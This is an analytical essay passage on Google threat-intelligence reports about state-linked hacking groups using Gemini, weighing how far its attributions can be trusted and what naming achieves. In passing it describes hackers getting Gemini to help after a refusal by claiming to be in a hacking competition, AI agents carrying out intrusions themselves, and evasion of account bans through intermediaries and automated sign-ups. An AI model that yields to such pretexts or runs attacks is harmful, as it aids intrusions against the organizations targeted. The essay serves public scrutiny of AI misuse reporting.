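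Mancini reported that John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said the autonomous attacks did not rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale". That sounds like the January 2025 finding with a bigger productivity gain. Yet two weeks earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had called machine-speed intrusions "a new paradigm" when introducing its advice to defenders.

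Both descriptions can be right, because attackers and defenders are in a race. Suppose a company takes seven days to install a security update. An attacker who needs ten days to turn the update into an exploit arrives too late. Cutting the time to eight days makes the attacker more productive but no more successful. Cutting it to one day leaves six days in which to break in. The method is the same throughout, but the last improvement lets the attacker do something that was previously impossible. (The numbers are invented.)

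Attackers seem to be getting that fast. After the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. A campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organizations, according to Riley. In one of them, the intruder gained control of the Windows network within minutes.

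Greater scale can also amount to a new capability. A large intelligence service could perhaps have hired enough people to do what APT45 did with thousands of prompts, but a small criminal gang could not. Townsend (2026) reported on the September update this way in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The same tools may change less for the states in the January report, which already had skilled staff.

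The volume may exaggerate the threat. Otto reported that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, but most did not work. Autonomous tools also leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to catch. According to Otto, GTIG counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025, but the count does not show how many of those attackers used AI, and a single month could be unusual.

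On balance, speed and scale can amount to a new capability when they let attackers reach targets they couldn't before, and evidence from late 2026 suggests this has begun to happen. The January report's distinction between asking a model for help and having it carry out part of an attack describes what changed better than the words "productivity" and "novel" do. A skilled person could have performed every step that exploit_agent took, but exploit_agent carried out attacks itself.

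## How far can outsiders trust the naming, and what does it achieve?

Outsiders can often check whether a hacking group works for a government, because other investigators have studied the same groups. But only Google can see a Gemini account's records, so outsiders cannot check whether the account belongs to one of those groups. Google's reports have helped defenders, but they have not stopped the best-known groups from using Gemini.

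### The missing evidence

GTIG publishes summaries of what hackers asked Gemini, and occasionally the prompts themselves, but not the signals it used to tie an account to a group. Readers can't tell whether a match depended on ten independent clues or on one. Florian Egloff, a research associate at the University of Oxford, argues more broadly that public attributions by states and security companies often lack transparency and verifiability.

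The usual argument for withholding the signals is that publishing them would teach hackers to hide them. If GTIG revealed that a recovery phone number had identified one group, every group that read the report would be more careful with phone numbers.

This is a good reason to withhold some evidence, but GTIG does not treat it as absolute. In November 2025, GTIG described how the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros had exposed its own control server by pasting a script into Gemini, even though any hacker could learn from that mistake. GTIG could probably say more about its other cases too. Giving a confidence level for each match, or the number of independent kinds of evidence behind it, would greatly help readers judge the attribution while revealing very little to hackers.

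Outsiders can partly check the naming against findings from other sources. The best-supported name in the reports is probably APT28. In June 2016, the security firm CrowdStrike blamed APT28 and a second Russian group for hacking the Democratic National Committee. Other firms agreed, and in July 2018 a US grand jury indicted Russian intelligence officers over the hack. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged five Chinese nationals over intrusions that security firms had attributed to APT41, another group named in the reports.

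Others have also examined some of the malware. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported PROMPTSTEAL, which was used against Ukrainian targets, under the name LAMEHUG. It linked the malware to APT28 with moderate confidence, whereas GTIG stated the link without qualification. The security firm ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, the Android malware that used Gemini to operate a phone, as GTIG acknowledged. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, another security firm, told TechTarget that the January 2025 findings closely matched his company's.

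All of this concerns groups, malware or general patterns of use, and none of it tests whether GTIG matched the right Gemini accounts to the right groups. PROMPTSTEAL did not use Gemini. To test the matches, someone from outside Google would have to inspect the account records in confidence. Microsoft and researchers at the RAND Corporation have separately proposed international bodies to investigate who is behind cyberattacks, and such a body could do this if Google gave it access to the records.

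### More than 20 countries, four descriptions

In January 2025, GTIG said that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, but it described only those from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, leaving at least 17 countries unnamed. The four it described are those the US government most often accuses of hacking, so readers may reasonably wonder whether Google, an American company, deliberately left out US allies.

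The report does not explain the choice. Volume is part of the reason, since Iran and China used Gemini most, but it explains less about Russia, which had only three hacking groups on Gemini, mostly making harmless requests. GTIG may have included Russia because readers would expect to see it and because its low use was interesting. The other countries may each have had one or two groups asking trivial questions, but nobody outside Google can tell without a list.

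The mention of Saudi Arabia, a US partner, is weak evidence against the idea that Google names only American adversaries. In February 2026 and again in May, GTIG listed it with China, Iran and Russia as a source of political satire and propaganda. But GTIG gave Saudi Arabia only one sentence in each update, and that sentence was about propaganda rather than hacking. GTIG gave no group name or figures, and it didn't say that the Saudi government was responsible.

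Google has withheld a government's name before. In posts from January and March 2021, its Project Zero team, which looks for unknown software flaws (zero-days), described hackers who had used 11 of them in nine months to attack iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers through infected websites. Patrick Howell O'Neill then reported in MIT Technology Review that the hackers were Western government operatives on a counterterrorism mission. *Google’s Project Zero Finds a Nation-State Zero-Day Operation* (Schneier, 2021) quoted O'Neill's finding that Google's teams knew who the hackers and their targets were. Project Zero does not normally attribute attacks, but Google's Threat Analysis Group does, and it also worked on the case.

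The name apparently never came out, according to Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*. Blechová's entry in a cyber law reference work, *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, could list the suspects only as "Western government operatives".

Google did expose the flaws, though, which shut the hackers out. The decision divided its staff. Daring Fireball's *Google’s Project Zero Exposed Zero-Day Bugs Being Exploited by Western Counterterrorism Agencies* (2021) quotes the justification that others would eventually use the same flaws. Google fixed the flaws as it would have for any other attacker, but did not name the friendly government behind the operation.

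Other American firms behave similarly. Sasha Romanosky, a former Pentagon official who studied the industry, told O'Neill that firms "specifically step away" from attributing US operations, in an extract reposted as dokmz's *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021). *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky and Boudreaux, 2021) contrasted this with a public tracker of state-sponsored incidents, which lists 22 as at least partly the work of the US government. American security firms mostly protect customers whom American spies have little reason to attack, so another possible explanation, besides reluctance, is that they see fewer US operations.

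Either way, the bias could enter before GTIG decides what to publish. GTIG looked for Gemini users connected to groups it already followed, and a firm that avoids investigating Western operations will have few Western groups to look for. The reports are so selective that they are poor evidence about which countries misuse AI most. But a selective list can still be accurate about the countries on it, and the omission of 17 other countries is not evidence that APT42 is innocent.

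### A seller reporting on its own product

Google has conflicting commercial interests in these findings, because alarming ones help it sell threat intelligence and other security products, while reassuring ones help it sell Gemini.

Google openly uses its threat reporting to market its products. The web page for the November 2025 update invites readers to "Contact Us & Get a Demo" before they reach the findings. A year later, Google announced that autonomous attacks had arrived and, in the same announcement, promoted AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to stop them. The January 2025 report served Google's other interest, presenting Gemini as safe, by concluding that Gemini's safeguards had restricted anything that would make attackers more capable.

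GTIG has also published findings that make Gemini look bad. It disclosed that hackers got around Gemini's refusals by pretending to be in a hacking competition, and that several malware families sent requests to Gemini's API. A company interested only in promoting its model could have withheld these cases, so publishing them is some evidence of good faith.

Still, Google chose which failures to disclose and how to describe them. GTIG reported that Gemini refused a China-linked hacker, then helped him once he mentioned a competition. It then wrote that the guardrails "provided safety responses during this activity", which is misleading because it was true only of the first request. In May 2026, GTIG wrote that it did not believe criminals had used Gemini to develop a zero-day exploit, but it didn't explain why. The statement may well be correct, but it is convenient for Google and outsiders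 can't check it.

On balance, Google's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how serious GTIG makes a threat sound than to doubt which country it names. Google would gain little by blaming Iran for someone else's hacking, and rival firms that follow the same groups would gladly point out the error. A motive is easiest to imagine for blaming China, because on the day the first report came out, Google was asking US policymakers to help American companies keep their lead in AI. Yet that report attributed the heaviest misuse to Iran, whose AI industry doesn't threaten Google.

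### How accused governments and scholars respond

China usually denies such accusations and disputes the evidence. After Mandiant published its APT1 report in 2013, China's defense ministry said that IP addresses could not prove where an attack came from, since hackers routinely use other people's. When Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2024 that two Chinese groups had used OpenAI's models, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a groundless smear.

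A denial alone is weak evidence, because a government would deny a true accusation as readily as a false one. But the technical objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to GTIG's Gemini reports than to APT1. Mandiant at least published figures on the addresses, so critics could argue about them.

China has gone beyond denials when the accuser was a government. *Attribution by Indictment* reports that after the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, China formally protested to the US ambassador and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. When attacks knocked Estonian websites offline in 2007, Russia said patriotic hackers were responsible, not officials. Romanosky and Boudreaux use this example to show how states benefit from working through people outside government.

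Russia and China now also make public attributions. *Striking the Right Balance* (Rupp, 2024) observes that states typically accuse their adversaries, and argues that they should therefore explain and justify going public. The same standard seems right for Google, whose list of culprits looks much like the US government's.

Scholars disagree about whether companies should publicly blame states for hacking. One argument in favor is that companies often make accusations sooner and in more detail than governments do. CrowdStrike accused Russia of the Democratic National Committee hack months before the US government did. Companies can also speak up when a government would rather not, perhaps because it does the same kind of spying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risky Business* notes that private accusations spare the US government the diplomatic consequences of making them, and quotes Ash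 Carter, then defense secretary, as saying in 2015 that officials "take notice" when firms expose hackers.

The same advantages can cause trouble. A company may publish a report at a bad moment for diplomacy, and foreign governments may suspect that US officials were behind it. Romanosky and Boudreaux warn that victims, journalists and other governments may come to rely on companies and sideline the US government. Companies can also contradict one another. After the 2014 Sony Pictures hack, credible firms disputed the official finding that North Korea was responsible. In another article, the Council on Foreign Relations says that the uncertainty lasted for weeks and undermined efforts to hold North Korea accountable.

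That episode can also be read as an argument for having many investigators, since critics would have challenged a mistaken accusation too. But disagreement is useful only if critics have evidence to examine. Only Google can study a Gemini account, whereas several firms could study the malware used against Sony.

### How other AI companies do it

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI had the user accounts, and Microsoft had years of experience tracking the groups. Two companies therefore examined the attribution, though they were hardly independent of each other, since Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. Google has both the user accounts and the tracking experience in-house. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, is the one GTIG calls APT28, so Microsoft's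 and Google's reports on it can be compared.

OpenAI's October 2025 report was often more cautious about names. It described some hackers by the language they used, such as Russian or Korean, without assigning them to a state, which gives readers less information but is also a more limited claim.

Anthropic went further in November 2025, when it attributed an espionage campaign run largely by its Claude model to a Chinese state-backed group. Security researchers criticized the public evidence as thin. The report lacked the usual technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other defenders search their own networks for the same intruders. Attackers who rely on common tools may leave few distinctive traces, so this evidence might be hard to produce, but the attribution is still hard to check without it.

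Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) uses the company's own labels for hackers, called Generative Threat Groups, and describes some of these groups as "suspected state-sponsored". Anthropic wrote that its cases were the most notable ones, not typical misuse, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, described one case as a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations. "Aligned" is weaker than "backed" and leaves open whether the Russian government ordered the campaign.

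Google has an advantage because readers can check its labels against earlier research. A reader who doubts that APT42 is Iranian can look up years of work on the group, much of it from before Gemini existed. When an AI company invents a label for its own users, readers have no earlier research to consult until other investigators connect the label to a group they know.

### What naming achieves

Defenders benefit most from details of how a group operates. In its November 2025 update, GTIG said that APT42 often impersonated people from prominent think tanks and sent invitations to events. A policy expert who knows this has a reason to phone the supposed host before opening an attachment. The group's name also helps, because defenders can use it to look up the group's other activities and usual targets. The country matters less for defense. For example, GTIG closed the accounts of UNC6418,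 a cluster that used Gemini to prepare phishing attacks, without tying it to any state.

Google can gain a lot just by watching how hacking groups use Gemini, as the case of TEMP.Zagros shows. The group pasted in a script that waited for encrypted requests, decrypted them, and then transferred files or ran commands. Defenders who know the control server's domain can block connections to it and search their records for computers that have already contacted it. With the encryption key from the script, they could in principle read traffic they had captured. GTIG wrote that the information helped it disrupt the wider campaign, but didn't explain exactly how.

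Google got this benefit by recognizing a hostile account and reading its prompts, which it could have done without publishing anything. Publication may even make such luck rarer. The benefit also depends on hackers continuing to use Gemini, so Google would see less of what they do if it closed every suspicious account at once. GTIG does not say how long it watches an account before closing it.

The best diplomatic precedent is encouraging, but it involved governments as well as a company. In 2015, a year after the indictment of the five officers, China and the United States promised not to hack each other's private companies. *Attribution by Indictment* cites reports that the volume of Chinese commercial theft fell after 2014, but cautions that the cause is unclear and that early declarations of success were premature. Mandiant's report had made the accusation public, but only governments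 could bring charges or negotiate a promise. GTIG's reports can do little more than supply material for such talks unless a government acts on them.

Naming hacking groups does not seem to deter them from misusing Gemini. The January 2025 report named APT42 and APT41. It said APT41 had asked Gemini for the IP address and other details of the system it was running on, without getting anything sensitive. By August, APT41 was using Gemini again, this time for help with code for several tools, including a framework for controlling hacked computers. APT42 had meanwhile used Gemini to try to build a "Data Processing Agent" that would turn ordinary questions into searches of sensitive personal data, for example to find the owner of a phone number or track someone's travels.

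GTIG reported APT42 again in February 2026, saying the hackers were giving Gemini a target's biography and asking for a persona that would get the target to respond. The same update described activity "likely associated" with APT41, so APT41's reappearance is less certain.

Public naming does not appear to be a strong deterrent, since both groups kept using Gemini after Google named them, even though Google was also closing accounts. This is not very surprising, because security firms had been writing about both groups for years. The new information in January 2025 was that Google could recognize them on Gemini, and they seem to have considered that an acceptable risk.

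The named groups' return to Gemini doesn't show that naming had no effect. Without it, they might have used Gemini more often or asked for more dangerous help, and GTIG publishes no totals that would reveal a decline. The reports are also bound to feature the groups that came back, because a group that quit Gemini or learned to hide its use would disappear from them. To separate these possibilities, Google would have to publish how much each group used Gemini before and after January 2025, along with figures for similar groups it had not named. Even those figures would miss the groups that hid successfully.

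Attackers seem to be adapting to account closures. In May 2026, GTIG described hackers who reached AI models through intermediaries that hid their identities, and who used software to register new accounts automatically as old ones ran out. Part of the motive was money, since new accounts come with free trials. But the same methods make it harder to link a prompt to a known group, and all of GTIG's naming depends on that link.
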